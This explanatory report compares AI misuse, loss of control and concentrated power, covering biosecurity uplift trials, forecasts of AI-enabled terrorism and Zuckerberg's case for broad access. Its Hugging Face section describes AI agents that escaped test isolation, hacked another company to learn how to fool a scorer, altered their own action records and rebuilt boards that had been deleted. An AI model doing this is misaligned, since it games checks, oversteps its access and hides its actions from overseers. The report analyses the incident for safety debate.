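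The trial could not rule out that AI helped. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with around 76 people in each group and 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The data do count against a very large effect, since most beginners with a mid-2025 chatbot still failed.

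A real attack would be harder than the trial in some respects, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a store of materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined group could practise for years and recruit someone with training, whereas the participants were volunteers paid by the hour.

The UK institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, and that models give more useful help with failed experiments than PhD-level experts do. But these findings are compatible with Active Site's result, in which some novices succeeded at hard tasks with only the internet, so some of the novices who succeeded with AI may have succeeded without it.

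### Why the laboratory result is ageing

How long Active Site's finding will hold depends on why AI helped so little. If the obstacle was poor manual skill, better models might change the result slowly, but if it was bad advice, each improvement in accuracy makes that less of a problem.

There is evidence for both. Participants in each group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. But according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The researchers concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked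 plausible but were wrong". Many participants also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy.

AI models tend to give better advice over time, and their users tend to become more experienced. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had them only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial would take a while, since the original needed four people's dedicated attention for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Developers now release new models every few months, so a careful laboratory trial will nearly always describe models that people have stopped using.

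Quicker tests of newer models give some idea of the trend. Anthropic's exercise with bacteriophages pointed to large uplift from Mythos 5.2, though it had no comparison group. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested whether AI agents could handle specialist biology software that normally takes an expert to run. Many of the seven models scored around 80% when asked which program suited a given job. They did worse when the question was set in a realistic scenario, and they operated the software with mixed reliability.

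Trained people may gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Neither Active Site's trial nor Zhang's measured this. This gap is serious because a terrorist group could recruit a biologist, and states already employ them. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

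### The case for doubt

Some sceptical arguments don't depend on AI models staying weak. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answers that most people do not want to commit it. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources that a biological weapon requires. In terms of the worked example, people who want to carry out an attack may be less likely than others to have the ability.

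Past attacks support his view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on Tokyo's underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The anthrax letters that reached American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal. Both attacks fell far short of what Bostrom means by devastation. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that terrorists' later experiments produced only crude weapons that killed few people, but it argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably change this.

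Terrorists also have easier options. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy argues that they have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Even a group with a perfect plan would need materials, some of which governments can control. The United States, for example, recently tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to the Greek site enikos.gr's account of *New York Times* reporting. He expects more danger from models designed for biological research.

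On present evidence, these arguments seem strong for lone amateurs but weaker for organised groups and states. The historical record comes from a time when few people had the necessary skill, so it doesn't show how many would have tried if it had been easy. There are also some signs of intent. According to the same Greek account, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, and some recent requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad.

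AI is already helping some terrorists with ordinary weapons. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security Newswire, describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading models since 2023 to make its bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. The researcher says none of this has yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear, and the interviews can't show how many more people died because of AI. But the skills involved are much easier to acquire than virology, and the group had plenty of people willing to use them. A 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should treat help with conventional attacks about as seriously as help with chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

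### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with Harvard's Belfer Center. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works backwards to the mistakes that allowed it. The paper concludes with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may happen.

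Casper explained the thinking behind them in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers borrowed these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. They expect the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards, because applying every known safeguard to a hosted model can make consistent misuse very difficult. Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

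Casper's prediction about the attacker's model is more useful than his prediction about timing, because a major attack through a well-guarded hosted model would plainly count against it, while the timing is too vague to be proven wrong soon. He thinks models already available in 2026 may be capable enough for large cyberattacks on companies or infrastructure. He is much less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from, though he mentions an attack in India whose planners had consulted models about toxic substances.

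Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety made a bolder forecast, telling The Irish Times in September that the coming year could bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". The published experiments can't support or rule out a forecast that specific, because none of them tested a skilled and determined group using the latest models. The first attack to meet the Belfer paper's definition may not involve biology. A terrorist group that shut down a country's payment systems and caused $1 billion of damage would qualify without killing anyone, and its success would provide very little evidence about whether the same group could start an epidemic.

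## Is misuse a larger danger than loss of control or concentrated power?

Misuse has a longer record of harm than loss of control, and most of its victims are easier to identify than those of concentrated power. That doesn't settle which danger is largest, because the worst outcome people fear from each has not happened yet. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether to worry most about criminals and terrorists, the AI itself, or the governments and companies that run it. This disagreement sharpened in July 2026, after AI agents broke into a company's servers even though no malicious user had told them to.

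### Four views of the main danger

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei counts misuse among the gravest dangers. He compares powerful AI to 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear from them. Even if they did exactly as they were told, terrorists could hire them. His main fear about misuse is still that AI will give malicious people the skill to make a biological weapon. He doubts an attack would come as soon as it became possible, but sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years. He worries less about hacking, because it is less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

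Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to make such a weapon may not want to. The work would take months of patience, the attacker might catch the disease, and an epidemic doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection", because motives change and terrorists have been patient before.

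Bengio and colleagues also treat misuse as a major risk, but they don't rank it against the others. Their 2026 report has four chapters on malicious use, one on loss of control, and none specifically on concentration of power, though this may only reflect where the most evidence exists. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

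In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If nobody can control such a system, it is as dangerous with a well-meaning owner as with a malicious one. Anthony Aguirre made a similar point about Meta's plans, asking what made the company think "they — or anyone" could control something so much smarter (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

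The usual argument for this view is that developers train a model by rewarding it for achieving many goals in many settings. Gaining power helps with nearly all of those goals, so the model may learn to seek power in general and then do so in the real world, at people's expense. Amodei replies that its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says they assume a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He accepts a weaker version, in which training is so unpredictable that some models will develop persistent and destructive behaviour for reasons nobody foresaw.

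Who has access to powerful AI matters only if the AI can be controlled. If control is possible but difficult, it matters a great deal whether the owner is careful, and a world with many careless owners is worse than one with few.

Others think powerful actors are the most likely to misuse AI. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that we should worry about AI helping established actors seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about small groups using it for destruction. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of worries, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

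Amodei classes all of this as misuse, though it is also concentration of power. Zuckerberg also puts concentration first, but he is more worried about monopoly, which need not involve misuse. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. On this view, warnings about dangerous users can help a few companies gain power.

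The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see misuse as a familiar kind of problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall that internet worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with safer software and faster repairs, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this was painful and don't expect a smooth transition to AI either. In an earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The comparison with worms fits hacking better than biological attacks, because victims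 of a worm could usually restore their files.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its own models could attack software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The test used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and on a more capable prototype meant only for research. OpenAI (2026) says it made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses in its public products, so that it could measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a way to reach the internet.

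Some of the problems were so hard that their writers suspected they were impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the models came to the same conclusion, which seems to have led them to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among the hardest 22%.

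OpenAI at first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any problem without solving it, but their messages showed concern that the scorer would notice. They also altered the records of their own actions. About 700 agents joined in the attack, a few at a time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

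The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut the intruder out and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Its staff found evidence that their own agents had carried out the attack only on 20 July, after an internal alert, and OpenAI said so publicly a day later. It had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report dates the first signs of the behaviour to May. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, OpenAI had at one point found and deleted the agents' message boards, but the agents set them up again.

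Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Staff first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, which kept the passwords and other secrets in the logs from leaving the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

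The damage was small for an attack on this scale. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI cut off its researchers' access to the prototype and admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme for security work. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

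### What the break-in is evidence of

People who fear loss of control had been predicting this event. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the mitigating facts: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had removed the usual restraints, and it may have built the test environment badly. He still calls the incident a textbook case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only doing what it was told. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

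OpenAI accepts much of this. It used the phrase "warning shot" itself, as IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. But the agents did not escape permanently, so the attack was not a loss of control in the graver sense that Bengio and colleagues use. Alexander cites the writer Samuel Hammond, who similarly distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue" one that has left its developer's servers and is evading human control. The distinction is less comforting than it sounds, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing, but it took a week to find out.

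The title of IANS Research's article suggests a more ordinary reading: a company ran a risky test with weak isolation and poor monitoring, then reacted slowly, and security staff already know the remedies. This is roughly what we would expect if AI is a manageable technology, and OpenAI's promised repairs are mostly remedies of this kind. But OpenAI still failed, even though it had every reason to watch these agents closely and more expertise than almost anyone. Companies with less expertise and less reason to watch closely will soon run equally capable agents.

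People who put misuse first can point out that a criminal could deliberately order the kind of attack these agents carried out by accident. OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common as models with these skills spread. Hugging Face's response, however, supports wider access. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) stresses that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help Hugging Face, and an open one, GLM-5.2, did help. Ng is right about what happened, but a malicious user can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. If OpenAI had given Hugging Face vetted access before the attack, Hugging Face might not have needed an open-weight model, though it would then have had to send the stolen credentials to somebody else's computers.

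The episode also supports some worries about concentrated power. Hugging Face could not name the culprit in its own account. OpenAI told the public who it was, and also chose which week the outside investigators would examine. Alexander asks how many similar incidents have gone unreported. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

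Casey Newton of Platformer reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Newton objects that Zuckerberg's essay redefines AI safety as a matter of who holds power and leaves out whether anyone can control the systems. If developers can't reliably restrain agents even in tests, Newton argues, it makes little sense to hurry to improve them and hand them to more people. (Newton discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.) The objection seems right, since no distribution of power among companies would have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment. But that doesn't make distribution unimportant, because the victim was better off for having a capable model that no other company could switch off.

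Some readers dismissed the affair as marketing, or said there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that OpenAI gains little from showing that it can't control its product, and that a company under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient.

### How each remedy affects each danger

A measure that reduces one danger can leave another unchanged or make it worse. The table compares three broad responses. Its entries are judgments about the likely direction of each effect, not measurements.

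| Response | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | Arms attackers and defenders alike; nobody can recall open weights | More people run powerful agents, often with weak monitoring; more outsiders can study the models | Falls, provided that people have several independent suppliers |
| Vetted access | Falls for as long as attackers lack an equivalent model | Little changes inside the developer's own laboratory; fewer careless users outside it | Rises, because somebody decides who gets in |
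| Slower development | Defenders gain time, but existing models remain available to attackers | Falls, if researchers use the time to improve control | May fall or rise, depending on who slows down and who enforces it |

Supporters of wide access hope that many AI systems will check one another, as people and institutions do. Amodei doubts that this would work against loss of control. People vary enormously, but AI companies train their models in similar ways, and many products may derive from a few underlying models, so a flaw in one could appear in most of them at once. A few bad systems could also do a lot of damage if attack is easier than defence. This is a serious objection, and although it would be weaker if developers used very different methods, there isn't much sign that they do.

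Wide access also does less to limit concentrated power if everyone depends on the same supplier. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, supports open-source AI but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta, even fully open ones.

Vetted access is mainly a remedy for misuse. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI before any customer was involved. Limiting the most capable models to fewer developers leaves fewer places where agents can escape like this, but it makes the competence of those developers far more important.

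The case for slowing AI development is strongest as a protection against loss of control. According to Platformer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called on the US government in July 2026 to develop a framework for slowing the pace. The effect of a slowdown on the concentration of power is much harder to predict. If only the most careful companies slow down, the others catch up. If a government makes all of them stop, the present leaders may keep their lead, and the government gains a great deal of authority over what anyone may build.

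### Likely harms and extreme ones

Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophes that humanity eventually recovers from and existential ones that it never does. Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power could each in principle cause either kind. An engineered pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave a civilisation that could rebuild, but humanity could not recover if an AI system permanently displaced it or if nobody could ever remove a dictatorship. Because nobody can learn from an existential mistake, some researchers would put prevention first even if the chance is low.

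Ranking these dangers by expected deaths instead of likelihood can reverse their order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next decade there is a 20% chance of a deliberate attack that kills 10 million people, and a 1% chance that humanity loses control of AI and all 8.3 billion people die. The attack is 20 times as likely, but its expected toll is 2 million deaths, compared with 83 million from loss of control, about 41 times as many. Misuse would have the higher expected toll only if the chance of losing control were below about 1 in 4,000. A similar calculation for concentrated power would be even harder, because much of the harm would be lost freedom rather than lost lives.

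Nobody knows whether the true probability is above or below that line. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as estimating a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that it has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. All of these people, like the 1,100 employees, chose to speak out, so their views show that some insiders share the fear but not how opinion divides among experts or the public.

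Someone who thinks such estimates are guesswork can reasonably give more weight to harms that have already happened. That favours treating misuse as the central problem for the next year or two. Criminals and states are already using AI to steal and spy, the models they need already exist, and the only loss of control on the scale of the Hugging Face attack did modest damage. The ranking is much less certain over a decade. If AI agents become far more capable and companies give them more to do, keeping control of them will matter more each year, and so will the identity of the few people who direct them.

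Misuse is central to the harms that are likely soon, but it is only one of three main concerns among the worst possible outcomes, and probably not the largest. Few malicious groups want to end civilisation and fewer still could do it, whereas an uncontrolled system or an entrenched dictatorship could do permanent harm without anyone intending to destroy the world. This judgment assumes that AI keeps improving quickly. If progress stalled near its present level, ordinary criminals would be the main worry for a long time.

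## Why might giving everyone powerful AI make the world safer?

The idea that a well-meaning majority with powerful AI can hold the malicious few in check predates today's models. Some companies that argued for it have since changed their minds.

### From OpenAI's founding to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both reproduced that wording. In the copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), the sentence ends at "as possible", without the word "safely".

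The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether sharing their work would help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single, vastly more powerful system, because nothing else could counter it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

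Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and replied that OpenAI should worry less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, a developer who just wants to finish first. Alexander would consider it better news than he expected if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control a superintelligence. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it. Dr. Amoral can work faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers all join the careful side. Once Dr. Good publishes the designs, Dr. Amoral no longer needs those researchers, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

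Alexander accepted that spreading AI widely would make sense if it improved slowly and people could control it easily. But he feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman ability within weeks, which would leave no time for many AIs to balance one another. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, called such a jump unlikely because an AI must gain knowledge by interacting with the world. It added that governments could detect secret AI systems by the resources they use.

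Eleven years later, Alexander's fear about speed has not come true. Progress has been very fast, but several companies have advanced almost together. His fear about control looks better founded. OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so neither controlling agents nor detecting their attacks seems easy.

In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, sent Alexander's post to Musk, one of the people it criticised, and warned that making AI open source was no "panacea", according to emails from a later court case published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science.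 Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued, and argued that it still provided broad access because hundreds of millions of people used its free version.

Others looked for a middle position. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom judged that openness would mostly benefit society in the short term but have complex longer-term effects. A post from the Future of Life Institute argued for a compromise because complete openness and complete secrecy both looked very bad.

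Supporters of wide access revived their argument in 2023 in reply to warnings about human extinction. In an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as something people own and control "like any other technology", and wanted governments and companies to use it to defend against misuse. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, warned that fear of AI would leave a few companies in control of it.

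### Zuckerberg's version

Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026 is the fullest statement of the argument so far. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

In the essay, Meta's head asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court with a bad case. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could probably break into almost anything, but giving everyone one would help harden every system.

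We can restate the general argument as five premises. Altman gave the first in 2015, and the other four come from Zuckerberg's essay.

1. Most people mean well, so a capability that reaches everyone reaches far more potential defenders than attackers.
2. Defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and will therefore get more intelligence out of the same models.
3. When many people use capable models, they find and repair weaknesses that would otherwise remain.
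4. People, companies and governments with competing interests check one another.
5. A laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself has power that nobody else can check.

The argument also depends on an unstated sixth premise, that people can use AI defensively in time to cancel out the harm others do with it. Most of the objections are about this premise. The first three premises are empirical, though the second is a forecast. The fourth is partly a theory about how societies stay stable, and the fifth depends on what one thinks governments can do.

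### Good intentions and computing power

The first premise is almost certainly true, but well-meaning people make the world safer only if they use their AI for protection. Zuckerberg uses his agent to plan recipes for weekend baking with his daughter. Most people will have similar priorities, and will leave defence to security staff, scientists and the police unless their agents protect them automatically. The ratio of good to bad users also matters much less when a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

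Zuckerberg bases the second premise on the fact that, in free societies, the police and the armed forces have more weapons and intelligence than criminals do. He expects them to have more computing power too, and sometimes better models. He is likely to be right about the totals, but attackers can choose where to use what they have. For illustration, suppose that defenders hold 99% of the world's computing power, spread evenly over 10,000 organisations, and one group of attackers holds the other 1%. If the attackers use all of it against a single organisation, they have about 100 times as much computing power as their victim.

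Sharing repairs can reverse that result. If all 10,000 organisations run the same software, a repair that one of them finds can protect the rest, so each benefits from the defenders' full 99%. Their advantage therefore depends on how well they pool their work and how quickly everyone installs the repairs. A hospital with an old, custom-built records system gains little, because repairs to other organisations' software mostly don't apply to its own.

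The premise is also weaker for hostile states, which have their own data centres. Zuckerberg would keep American export controls on advanced chips for this reason, so he does not want everyone to have the same computing power.

Zuckerberg himself raises a more serious problem, which is that an AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computers. A laboratory with 1% of the world's computing power could then get slightly more intelligence from it than everyone else combined gets from the other 99%. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories would reach this point at about the same time. He also wants companies committed to his approach to build enough capacity that they can stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. Neither is guaranteed, and the second requires companies to restrain themselves when, by his own account,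 holding back means falling behind.

### Repairs, rivals and closed laboratories

Zuckerberg supports the third premise with the history of open-source software, where many people can look for flaws in a program and then install the improved version. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute objects, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, that this has little to do with deliberate misuse. Volunteers may well improve an open-weight model, but a criminal will ignore their work and remove the model's safeguards.

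Wroe is right about the models themselves. The better case for wide access is that people can use capable models to repair other systems, including small ones that no large company looks after. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse attack logs, though Zuckerberg cites it as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. This single case doesn't show that wide access makes most systems safer. That depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, which people can measure.

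The fourth premise draws on markets and democracy, where rivals limit each other's power. Wroe compares it to the American slogan that only "a good guy with a gun" can stop a bad one, and says gun death figures count against it. He adds that nobody can assume the result would be stable. During the Cold War, strategists spent whole careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between mainly two players, whereas Zuckerberg's plan would involve 8.3 billion.

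The best reply to the gun comparison is that AI can repair the flaw an attacker needs, whereas a gun cannot make its owner bulletproof. As for stability, billions of people already live among strangers who could hurt them, and societies did not have to solve a problem in game theory first. This is only partly reassuring, because strangers seldom attack each other partly for fear of the police and partly because one person can usually do only limited damage, and AI might weaken both protections.

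In Zuckerberg's plan, everybody has AI and the state has more of it. The police would still have to find out who was responsible for an attack, which can be hard, as Hugging Face discovered in July. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he also promises personal agents with a fully private mode, which would make identifying them harder because not even Meta could see what a user does. Filters could still refuse some requests automatically in private mode, but Meta's staff could not look for patterns of abuse across conversations.

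Zuckerberg says it would be most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Wroe calls this a false choice, arguing that the alternative to minimal safeguards is sensible regulation by elected governments, and that nobody proposes giving governments unlimited AI and citizens none. Alexander made a similar point in 2015, predicting that the US government would act against any company that began to rival its power.

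Zuckerberg's supporters can answer that a government cannot regulate what it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, decided which week of the Hugging Face attack outsiders could examine. This is a good reason to distrust closed laboratories, but it supports letting outsiders inspect them, which is a far smaller step than releasing the models to everyone.

### Lawyers, hackers and viruses

The lawyer example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A trial has a judge, both sides have to appear and follow the same rules, and the loser can often appeal. Neither side gains anything by acting before the other has a lawyer. Under these conditions, equal ability on both sides probably does lead to better decisions.

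Even in court, Meta's plan might give everyone better representation than they have today without closing the gap between rich and poor. Zuckerberg would offer a free version of the AI to billions of people and sell additional computing power by auction. If an AI lawyer finds better arguments with more computing power, the richer side can still buy an advantage.

Hacking has no judge, but attackers and defenders work on the same systems, so defenders can remove the flaws that attackers can use. After a break-in, a company can often restore its data from backups. But who acts first matters much more than in court. If both sides receive an equally capable model at the same time, attackers can start at once, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and wait for users to install it.

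Wroe therefore doubts that the world would reach a balance without first going through a period of "carnage", which might do permanent damage. Zuckerberg expects wide access to be "definitively" better for security once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning proven free of certain kinds of flaw. His prediction doesn't cover how dangerous the years before then would be.

The best answer to the danger of a first strike is to give defenders a head start. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models and send engineers to help repair critical systems. He also accepts that the government might have an advantage in using advanced systems for a time. This is a sound answer for power stations and banks if the repairs are finished before the public release, but it means that some people get the capability before others.

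An attacker who releases an engineered virus doesn't have to outwit anyone's AI, and victims can't be restored from a backup as computers can. If everyone had a superintelligence, it might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to test, manufacture and inject it while the disease spread. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve treatments more quickly, which would shorten part of that delay.

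He also urges humility about biological risk, because there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, which he thinks may be because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Platformer objects that he never explains how this would work for "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. I can find no good reply in the essay's own terms, since a policy of learning from the first example assumes that the first example is survivable.

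### Access and power

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has argued for decades that no single group should control advanced AI. According to a survey of reactions by Jim Shimabukuro, Goertzel agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but disputes almost everything about the plan. His main objection is that a balance of power among a system's users is different from power over the system itself. If everyone's personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, Meta keeps the power and people only have access to it. He compares this to "home ownership in a company town".

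Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make a related point in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in poorer countries as a benefit to people there. With hindsight, they write, Facebook was the main beneficiary. They fear that a company supplying AI to billions of people could give them new abilities while becoming more powerful itself.

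Zuckerberg's best reply is that Meta also releases open-weight models. On the day of the essay, it announced one called Muse Glimmer and said a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Meta decides later, which gives them real power, though only over that version. Zuckerberg has also said Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, so that he doesn't make these decisions alone.

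This reply works for people who run their own models, but most of the billions he has in mind will use a hosted agent. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone’s hands* points out that Meta would still decide which tools reach them and what limits those tools have. Goertzel's objection also leaves Meta with an awkward choice. It can give users full control only by giving up its ability to stop the criminals among them, and if it keeps that ability, it keeps much of the power that Zuckerberg says nobody should hold. Access alone still gives some protection to people who can easily switch suppliers.

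### Exceptions and interests

Zuckerberg changed his position on biological threats between two pieces published within a fortnight. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that in a *Wall Street Journal* article on 28 July, he favoured broad access as the answer to cyberattacks, but for threats such as biological ones he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly. In the August essay, he puts more weight on developing cures faster and on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He still asks laboratories to reduce these risks, but he no longer specifically calls for coordination on deploying models.

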